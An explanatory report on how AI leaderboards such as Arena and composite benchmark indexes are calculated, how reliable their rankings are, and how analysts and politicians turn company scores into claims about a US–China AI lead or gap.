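# AI leaderboard rankings and national prestige in the US–China rivalry

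## What AI leaderboards are and why governments care about them

An AI leaderboard is a public, regularly updated list that ranks AI models by test scores, user votes or usage. Researchers and companies made these lists to compare products. Politicians, journalists and investors now also read them as a sign of which country is ahead in AI. They did so after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, and again when another Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place in a ranking in July 2026.

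Many leaderboards start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the early versions of ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark, the tasks are small puzzles made of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule behind a few solved examples and apply it to a new grid, and its score is the share it gets right. Companies care about such scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI. Benchmarks also matter to regulators, because the European Union's AI Act relies on them to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. After reviewing about 100 critical studies, Eriksson and colleagues support the view that no benchmark is neutral, because somebody has to choose what to test and what counts as success.

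Other rankings don't use a fixed test. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare two anonymous answers to a question. OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, ranks models by how much text they process. Apple's App Store ranks apps by downloads, and DeepSeek's app led its US chart of free apps in January 2025. These rankings measure different things, but a headline can call the leader of any of them "number one." An app can climb a download chart because it is free and in the news, which has little bearing on how well its model solves grid puzzles.

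A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026. The developer of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek R1, publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail them by some months, so each country can claim first place in one category.

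US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They exist partly to hold Chinese developers back, so many people see a high rank for a Chinese model as evidence of whether the policy is working. In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts writes that DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia H800 chips obtained before the controls covered that chip in October 2023.

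### Prestige, capability and commercial reputation

National prestige is the standing a country has because others believe it excels at something they value. It can differ from the country's capability, which is what its companies and laboratories can do. If a laboratory keeps its best model private, the model adds to the country's capability but not to its prestige. Tuning a model to please leaderboard voters can also win a country admiration that the model's performance on other tasks would not justify.

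A company's commercial reputation matters to its customers, lenders and job applicants. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI on a leaderboard, the two firms' reputations change but American prestige does not. Governments become concerned when a Chinese firm overtakes both.

States sometimes spend money to influence what others believe about them. In *The Price of Prestige*, Gilady compares some government purchases to Veblen goods, which people want more as the price rises because the expense itself displays status. Her examples include showy space programmes and weapons that a country does not need and cannot maintain. A review for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, applied the idea to President Trump's 2018 plan for a Space Force, which he called "great for the psyche of our country".

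The theory only partly fits AI. Huge data centres are conspicuous, but their owners also expect to sell what the machines produce. And DeepSeek won much of its admiration for how little it had reportedly spent on training, which is close to the reverse of a Veblen good.

Theories of status help explain why governments care about leaderboards. Political scientists usually define a state's status as its rank within a group of peers, which depends on what the group collectively believes. Governments therefore watch their rivals more closely than they watch the rest of the world. In one version of the theory, these beliefs change rarely, and mostly after events that are public, dramatic and hard to misread. A change in first place on a leaderboard fits that description better than a gap in scores that narrows a little each month.

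Leaderboards also appeal to governments because other ways of ranking states are vague. Beaumont (2020), in *Statuskonkurransens Grammatikk*, notes that observers seldom agree on where states rank, even within a single area of policy. A leaderboard provides a number, which people may use in these disagreements whether or not it measures what they disagree about.

Leaders and scholars readily agree that status matters, but there is much less evidence of when it matters or how much. For instance, statistical studies have produced conflicting results on whether states go to war more often when their status lags behind their power.

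### What happens when someone ranks countries

There is better evidence that published rankings can influence governments, though it comes from outside technology. From the mid-2000s the World Bank ranked countries by how easy it was to do business in them, based mainly on the time and cost that regulations imposed on firms. The Bank chose a single ranking deliberately. Its staff wrote in 2005 that politicians and journalists found one rank easy to understand, and that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

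Many governments wanted a higher rank on the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) collected English-language news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials of 26 countries on the index. Officials from half of those countries had publicly committed to a target rank. In 2012, Vladimir Putin issued decrees to raise Russia from 120th place in 2011 to 50th in 2015 and 20th in 2018.

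More than 50 states went further and set up committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these states made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other states. They rose 11 places in the ranking while the others fell 13. They also gained more places per reform, about 1.03 compared with 0.55. Doshi and colleagues infer that the committees helped governments choose reforms with the ranking in mind.

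That inference is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it. Governments that already cared about their rank were presumably the most likely to form a committee, and the Bank's data do not record when each committee began. A government could also rise in the ranking without making it easier to build. A separate study compared the Bank's measures, which were based on formal law, with surveys of firms, and found that firms in some low-ranked countries obtained construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones.

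States had other reasons to listen to the World Bank, because it had money to lend. Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), studied a ranking by a single government, the annual US report on human trafficking. They found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report included them, and also when they were on its "watch list". A ranking can put pressure on a government through domestic politics, the professional pride of the officials responsible, and the reactions of investors or other outsiders. Its influence depends heavily on who produces it. They suggest that a competitiveness index from Switzerland carries more weight than the same index would if Russians had produced it.

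In *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, Kelley and Simmons (2019) attribute much of the influence of such rankings to repeated comparison, which keeps governments worried about their own reputation and their country's. AI leaderboards repeat the comparison often because new models are released frequently.

People who compile influential rankings also come under pressure. China led an effort to have the World Bank drop its Doing Business ranking. A later investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found that the office of Jim Kim, then the Bank's president, had pushed for changes of method that would raise China's score, as Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reported in 2021. Kristalina Georgieva, a former chief executive of the Bank who by then led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her own role. The World Bank (2021)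 ended the report that September, citing irregularities in the data for its 2018 and 2020 editions.

A government can raise its place in these rankings by changing, for example, the law on building permits. AI leaderboards rank models that belong to companies, and a minister cannot raise a model's score that way. The research therefore gives good reason to expect governments to notice and quote AI leaderboards, but weaker grounds for expecting a particular policy to follow.

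### Two precedents: Sputnik and the TOP500

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The scale of the foreign reaction surprised even Soviet leaders. In 1958 President Eisenhower argued that a lasting gap in space technology would threaten American leadership and security, and the United States founded NASA that year. By January 1960 the CIA had a table comparing American and Soviet achievements in fields as specialized as geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape.

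The larger spending came after a second shock, in April 1961, when the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. In May President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing. He had looked for the least ambitious feat that would clearly beat the Soviets, and NASA advised that only a crewed landing offered a sure chance. That October the White House received an American government poll in which 78 per cent of Britons said the Soviets led in space and 7 per cent said the Americans did. The Apollo programme cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times the cost of the wartime atomic bomb project.

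In the records, officials are unusually frank about seeking prestige. Weeks before the speech to Congress, NASA's head and the defence secretary advised that successes in space bring prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value is marginal. In a taped meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told officials, "I'm not that interested in space." He also complained that nobody had heard of an expensive particle accelerator at Stanford that had supposedly made the United States first in the world.

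Kennedy can be described as buying symbolic capital, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for assets that are valuable because other people recognize them. On this reading, a state spends heavily when a rival threatens its standing and loses interest once the threat passes. The end of Apollo fits this pattern, since the last landing took place in 1972, three years after the United States had won the race. Sputnik fits less well because the rocket that carried it was an intercontinental missile, so Americans also had military reasons for alarm. Prestige is a better explanation than military need for Apollo, which required far larger rockets than any plausible weapon did.

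The TOP500 resembles an AI leaderboard. Since 1993 its compilers have ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year on one benchmark, LINPACK, which measures how quickly a machine solves a large set of linear equations. Operators choose whether to submit their machines. China's Tianhe-1A took first place in November 2010. In his State of the Union address in January 2011, President Obama mentioned that China had the fastest computer and called for more research spending in what he called "our generation's Sputnik moment".

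China took first place again in 2013 with Tianhe-2. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade that machine. A year later China's Sunway TaihuLight took first place with Chinese-designed processors, and China passed the United States in the number of machines on the list. The United States regained first place in 2018 with Summit. The US government added more Chinese supercomputing organisations to its trade blacklist in 2019 and 2021.

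By 2021 Chinese centres had built a new class of supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, but did not submit the machines to the TOP500 list. Outsiders learned about them mostly from scientific papers, including work that won a Chinese team that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in the field. The number of Chinese machines on the list fell from 228 in November 2019 to 63 five years later. Observers commonly attribute the missing entries to fear of further sanctions. If they are right, Chinese authorities gave up the prestige of a high ranking to protect the capability. Because the list counts only submitted machines, it became a poor guide to how many each country had.

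Both precedents suggest that losing first place can help politicians argue for public money, and the TOP500 also suggests that winning it can invite countermeasures. Neither fits AI exactly. Governments paid for the rockets and for most of the record-setting computers, so first place was fairly direct evidence of what a state had chosen to fund. But companies build frontier AI models, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Governments still influence the result through chips, electricity, research funding and regulation, but a company's leaderboard rank reveals little about how much any of these contributed.

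In the RUSI commentary, Roberts finds few meaningful parallels between DeepSeek and Sputnik. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could build on the rest because the firm had published its models, whereas American engineers had no such access to Sputnik. Roberts thought a real shock might instead come from, for example, Chinese firms using cheap models across the economy until a productivity gap became obvious. A ranking of test scores would be a poor way to detect such a shift.

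### From a score to a release decision

A leaderboard ranking affects a government only if several people act on it. Someone calculates a score for a company's model. An official, analyst or journalist then treats that score as a national result, and news coverage spreads the claim. Politicians may use it to argue for subsidies or for tighter or looser export controls, and investors may buy or sell shares in the companies involved. Developers watch these reactions, which may affect how soon they release their next model and how long they test it first.

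The chain can break at any point. The lead may be too small to mean anything, or reporters may ignore it. A politician may have wanted the policy for years and picked a ranking that supported it, in which case the ranking did not affect the policy. The step from public pressure to an earlier release matters most for safety, but it is hard for outsiders to observe because companies rarely publish why they chose a release date.

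## How a leaderboard place is calculated and how reliable it is

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models without seeing their names. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Visitors can also choose models by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the ranking.

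Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that Arena asks voters for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because many different people are unlikely to grade by one standard. Later evidence from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) supports that choice. The study covered 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent, so voters had become harder to please. But their preferences between the two models held steady, and the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend during 2024.

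### From votes to scores

Arena applies several filters to its votes before it calculates rankings, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). One removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4 per cent of votes. Another thins out very common prompts and removes about 10 per cent. Since September 2025 Arena has also excluded users whose votes look arbitrary.

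Arena had been turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May 2026 it started counting the votes from them. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena now estimates both biases and corrects for them.

A plain win percentage would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

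P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it places A above C.

Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. In December 2023, LMSYS, the research group then running the site, announced a switch away from Elo. Its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that a fixed version of a model does not improve with practice, so the order of its contests should not matter. Arena kept Elo's 400-point scale, and people still often call the results Elo scores.

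*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that giving each model a single rating understates the gap between closely related models. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their decisive contests, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so it matters more to a company comparing a new version of its model with the old one than to anyone asking which model is first.

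Uneven numbers of votes are a bigger problem for rankings. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and that otherwise a newer model could look stronger than it was. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to pairings that occur often. This balances the calculation, but a new model's score is still uncertain because it has few votes.

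### What a ten-point lead means

Suppose model A has a rating of 1510 and model B has 1500. The exponent in the formula is −10/400, or −0.025, and 10 to that power is about 0.944. The chance that A wins a vote is therefore 1/1.944, or 51.4 per cent. With a lead of 100 points, A would win 64 per cent of the time, and with a lead of 400 points, 91 per cent.

Leaving ties aside, the 95 per cent margin of error on a close contest is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of votes. The two models need about 4,600 head-to-head votes to shrink that margin to 1.44 percentage points, the gap between A's expected 51.4 per cent share and an even split. Even then, A's observed lead would exceed the margin only about half the time, because luck is as likely to push the observed share below 51.4 per cent as above it. A four-in-five chance of detecting the lead takes about 9,500 votes. For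 a lead of 100 rating points, about 50 votes give an even chance of detection.

Arena can compare two models with fewer direct matchups because it also uses each model's results against other models. But as of January 2024, it had collected an average of only about 8,000 votes per model across all opponents.

When two models are nearly level, a handful of votes can decide which is first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tested this on older Arena data in which two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top two places. Removing two votes, 0.003 per cent of the total, swapped their positions. Both votes had favoured a much weaker model over the version that moved into first place.

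### Intervals, ranks and separate boards

Arena publishes a 95 per cent confidence interval with each score. The interval narrows as a model receives more votes. It accounts only for chance variation in which votes came in, not for differences between voters and the general public or attempts to rig the result.

Arena used to give models the same rank when their intervals overlapped. It now gives every model its own rank, in order of score, and prints a "rank spread" beside it. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval. The scores below are invented to show the difference.

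| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank under the old rule | Rank now | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1494–1506 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1495 | 1488–1502 | 1 | 2 | 1–2 |
| C | 1480 | 1475–1485 | 3 | 3 | 3–3 |

With the same votes, A and B shared first place under the old rule, but A holds it alone under the current one. Readers now have to check the last column to learn that B might be as good. The current table contains more information, but it also always gives headline writers a single winner.

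Arena runs separate boards for different kinds of work, and a model can lead one and trail on another. The text board covers general conversation. The WebDev board, which Kimi K3 led in July 2026, covers front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. Since February 2026, Arena has divided that board into single-page and multi-file projects. On 28 July 2026, Arena opened a board for full-stack coding, which adds the parts of an application that run behind the scenes.

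The Agent board, which opened in June 2026, relies less on votes. It ranks models on what happens during working sessions, such as how often users have to correct them. Arena is still adjusting these measures, and many models changed rank when it revised its measure of command-line reliability in October 2026.

Specialised boards also have fewer votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 5 million votes for the text board and roughly 100,000 for the coding and search boards. A lead on the coding board is therefore likely to be less certain than a lead of the same size on the text board.

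### Fixed tests and composite indexes

A benchmark avoids some of these difficulties because every model gets the same tasks and a mathematics problem usually has a right answer, so the result does not depend on voters' taste. It still depends on who ran the test, which is often the developer. Two developers can give their models different instructions, numbers of attempts or amounts of computing time, and then publish scores that look comparable.

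A benchmark also may not measure the ability it is named for. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half either used a disputed definition of the ability they were supposed to measure or didn't define it. Nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

Fixed questions and their answers can also leak into a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers, a problem known as contamination. Developers can get a similar effect without copying any questions by training on examples that closely resemble the test. Branford and Kraft report suspicions that some developers have done this for SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark.

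FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its creation and used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The two organisations kept the funding private until then, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This does not prove that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had to take the score on trust without knowing that the company being tested had paid for the test.

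A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. The best known comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the tests itself, which removes some of the differences between developers' testing methods. Someone still has to choose which benchmarks to include and how much weight to give each one. Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 70 in science, while model B scores 76 and 82. With equal weights, A leads by 80 to 79. If science counts for 60 per cent, B leads by 79.6 to 78. A close lead may therefore reflect a choice of benchmarks or weights that someone else could reasonably have made differently.

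### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that a few large companies had found ways to do well on Arena, even though its changing prompts were supposed to make it hard to game. They combined records of about 2 million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

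Singh and colleagues objected mainly to testing before release. A developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, compare their scores, and release one. Only that version's score appeared on the public board. To count these versions, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Including Arena's board for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it.

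A developer who picks the best score from many versions of a model gets a higher score even if all the versions are equally good, because luck affects every score. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them.

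Arena, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, and the intervals of the two different versions also overlap, but it does not answer the complaint, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

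LMArena had a stronger case on the size of the gain. Simulations by Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points from testing ten versions but about 50 points from testing twenty, and these figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers had assumed. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, with the gain shrinking as people voted on the released model. Eleven points corresponds to winning 51.6 per cent of votes, which could reorder two nearly tied models but would not turn a poor model into a leader.

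New votes remove the effect of luck, but a version that Arena's voters actually prefer to the others will keep its advantage after release. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the version Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other users, and the two sides could disagree about this even if they accepted all the same figures.

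### Access to votes and prompts

A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt visitors send to that model, so it can learn what they ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. LMArena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9 per cent rather than 8.8. Most of the gap arises because the 8.8 per cent covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists open-weight models separately, and the two shares add up to 38.6 per cent.

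The advantage is larger if visitors repeat prompts. About 7 per cent of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. LMArena has said that around 70 per cent of each month's prompts are fresh, so nobody can predict what a model will face. But by that figure around 30 per cent are not fresh, and a developer can learn which subjects and styles are common without knowing the exact questions.

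Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much such data could help. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of material, of which 0, 30 or 70 per cent came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of a Llama model. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the time, the copy with 30 per cent won 42.7 per cent, and the copy with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, the copy with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the copy with none, 65.9 per cent against 66.5.

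LMArena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not the live Arena. The objection is fair, and the experiment does not measure how many points a company would gain on the real leaderboard. It does show that a model can get much better at answering Arena-style questions without gaining knowledge in other areas.

Retired models' scores can also mislead, because they reflect the questions people were asking when the models were active. Arena regularly stops showing older models to voters. Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had practically disappeared, although Arena officially listed only 47. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would get little credit for it.

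### Llama 4 and Arena's new rules

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Many users were puzzled because they did not find it that good. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality", different from the one it released to the public, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

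The episode is better evidence of a misleading rank than any simulation, because the public could not use the model that earned second place. It also shows the appeal of tuning for style. Voters may like a long answer with headings and bullet points for reasons unrelated to its content, so Arena can adjust its scores for length and formatting, but that adjustment would not correct for a friendlier tone.

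In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

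In September 2025 Arena began marking a score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough people have voted on the public version. This deals with luck in the early votes, and readers see the warning when news coverage is likely to be heaviest. Arena has also published its ranking code, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on the votes it releases.

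Arena has not adopted the paper's main recommendation, to publish the score of every version a company tests. Arena still says in its FAQ that developers try varying numbers of code-named models and that a score becomes public only if the company releases that model. When Arena first responded to the paper, the programmer Simon Willison complained that letting companies publish only their best result encourages them to game the ranking and hides useful information about their other attempts. Arena has a commercial reason to keep these developers happy because it sells them evaluations.

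### Manipulation in 2026

Fleisig and colleagues showed in November 2026 that outsiders could distort this kind of ranking as well. They took a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and calculated how adding dishonest or carefully chosen votes would change the ranking. They did not test this on the live site.

The simplest attack is to vote dishonestly. Someone who wants to promote model A can vote for it whenever it appears, and otherwise vote for the worse of the two answers, which lowers the scores of A's stronger rivals. This lifted some models by 15 places, and a slower method that recalculated the scores after every vote lifted some by 20. The attacker has to recognise the anonymous models, but this was fairly easy, as the researchers could identify open-weight models from their answers with more than 80 per cent precision.

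In another attack, voters judge honestly and the attacker chooses only the prompts. Adding contests in Hungarian moved Reka Core, a model from a small American company, from 33rd place to 18th. A developer could also enter extra copies of another model that loses to the developer's own model but beats its rivals. Combining this with well-chosen prompts moved one model up 45 places.

Those are the most dramatic cases, and models already near the top were harder to move. Raising a model two or three places was much easier and often took fewer than 2,000 added votes. The number of added votes needed grows roughly in line with the number already on the board, so the text board, with its 5 million votes, is much harder to manipulate than the coding boards. Arena's filters for suspicious voters would presumably stop some attempts, though they are less suited to catch honest votes on selected questions.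 Fleisig and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone has done this to help a company or a country.

### How to read a first place

First place on an Arena board means that Arena voters preferred the model's answers slightly more often than they would have if it were only equal to its rivals. If its rank spread is 1–1, the votes also separate it clearly from second place. If the spread is 1–4, it is more accurate to say the model is among the leaders. A "preliminary" mark is a good reason to wait a few weeks before relying on the rank.

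The voters' preferences are a reasonable guide to which chatbot people will enjoy using. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgments. But Arena's visitors choose the questions, and their interests are uneven. One collection of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Voters may also miss a mistake that is stated confidently. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful and do much less to ensure that they are correct, honest or safe. A hospital choosing a model would need other tests, as would a government trying to judge whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

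A higher score on a fixed benchmark is evidence that a model solved more of a particular set of problems under particular conditions. That evidence is stronger if an independent group ran the test and kept the questions private. The best evidence that one model is more capable than another is a large lead that lasts for months and appears on several boards and independent tests. News of a first place usually comes out before anyone can check for such a lead.

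## How company scores are turned into a national lead or gap

Leaderboards rank models, so anyone who wants to say that China is 3 per cent or eight months behind the United States has to decide which models belong to each country, how to summarise their scores, which unit to measure the gap in and on what date to compare them. Analysts have made these choices differently and reached very different answers, sometimes about the same model.

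### Which country a model belongs to

Most analysts assign a model to the country of the company that developed it. That is usually easy, but Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American owner. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, lists DeepMind's models under both the United States and Britain. In its summary, however, Epoch credits the United States alone with every frontier model since 2023, including DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro.

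Where a company is based also reveals little about what went into its model. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes between what Chinese developers get from domestic chips, researchers and data and what they get from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The post's main question is whether China would catch up if American companies deliberately slowed down. The current gap doesn't settle this, because Chinese developers might also slow down if they had less to copy.

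### Best model, top 20 or share of usage

The simplest summary compares only each country's best model. Epoch does this with its composite Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese model trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

On 18 October 2025, 14 of the top 20 models on the OpenCompass leaderboard were Chinese, according to DW's *China's AI ambitions target US tech dominance* (2025), but American models still held the highest places. A journalist could truthfully report from this list either that China dominated the top 20 or that the United States was ahead.

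A country also does better on a count if it has many developers releasing many similar models. According to Chinese state media cited by DW, Chinese developers had released more than 1,500 large language models by July 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's total. China's fourteen places in the top 20 are good evidence that it has several strong AI companies, but they don't show that any of these companies has the strongest model.

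Usage figures favour China even more. OpenRouter counts usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. From 3 to 9 August 2026, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 34.25 trillion tokens and American models 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). Chinese models therefore accounted for 79 per cent of the two countries' combined total.

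The figures in the same article could have supported the opposite headline. In one week, American usage on OpenRouter had more than doubled while Chinese usage had grown by 22 per cent, so China's lead had shrunk from about 6.4:1 to about 3.7:1.

OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through its own service, so it misses people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy access from Anthropic. Price also affects usage. The most-used model that week was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and Global Times cites an estimate from the bank UBS that developers typically pay 10 to 20 per cent as much for Chinese models as for foreign ones. The token count is good evidence that many software developers find Chinese models worth the money, but poor evidence of which country can build the most capable model.

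### What 2.7 per cent means

The most widely quoted percentage comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its 2026 edition put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. According to TNW (2026), a technology news site, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then had an Arena score of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's score.

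This percentage has no useful meaning. In Arena's formula, only the difference between two ratings affects the predicted votes, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, it would predict the same votes, but the American lead would become 8.4 per cent. The 39-point gap is more informative when put back into the formula, which predicts that voters would prefer Claude to the ByteDance model about 55.6 per cent of the time.

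TNW reported that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 per cent, and compared it with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. But the 2023 figures were differences in the share of questions that models answered correctly on fixed benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with a percentage of an Arena rating. The 2025 edition of the AI Index provides a better comparison, putting the American lead on Arena at 9.26 per cent in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On Stanford's measure, the gap narrowed sharply during 2024 and had widened slightly, to 2.7 per cent, by March 2026.

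### Where the 3 per cent figure comes from

The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on 9 October that the gap had fallen to around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the American financial-data company Bloomberg. In July, TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported earlier figures from the same source: 6 per cent in June, 9 per cent in May, and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months.

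Neither article explains how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates the gap. TNW describes it as a gap on "top AI benchmarks" and mentions LiveBench, which ranks models by test scores, so the figure probably doesn't come from Arena votes.

China Daily's article also quotes Stanford's figure for the gap, which does not confirm Bloomberg Intelligence's. In the spring of 2026, Stanford put the gap at 2.7 per cent, while Bloomberg Intelligence put it at roughly 10 per cent or more. As long as the analysts kept their method the same, Bloomberg's figures are more useful for following the trend than for judging how far apart the two countries are.

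### Why the same model can be one, five or 11 months behind

A lag in months is easier to picture than a percentage, but it also depends on several choices. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), works through them for Kimi K3, shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the model in July 2026. It distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is the time since American models first reached Kimi K3's level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level.

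The backward-looking gap was about a month and a half on the composite index from Artificial Analysis and about five months on Epoch's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools. Kimi K3 was strong at coding. Epoch's index also includes hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

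The analyst then estimated a forward-looking gap of 11 months by extending the trend in Chinese scores until it reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. This forecast is much less certain than the backward-looking figures. The Chinese trend could change, and the analyst had to estimate Mythos Preview's score because Epoch had not published one.

Timing affects all these figures because companies release models at irregular intervals. The gap tends to look smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one. A developer can also be further ahead than its release dates suggest. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The analyst also believes American companies test their models for longer before release than Chinese companies do, which could add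 about a month to the real gap.

In September 2026, ABC News wrote in the headline of *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that China "closes the technology gap with the US". Ten weeks later, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned on the technology site Tom's Hardware that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". The headline listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

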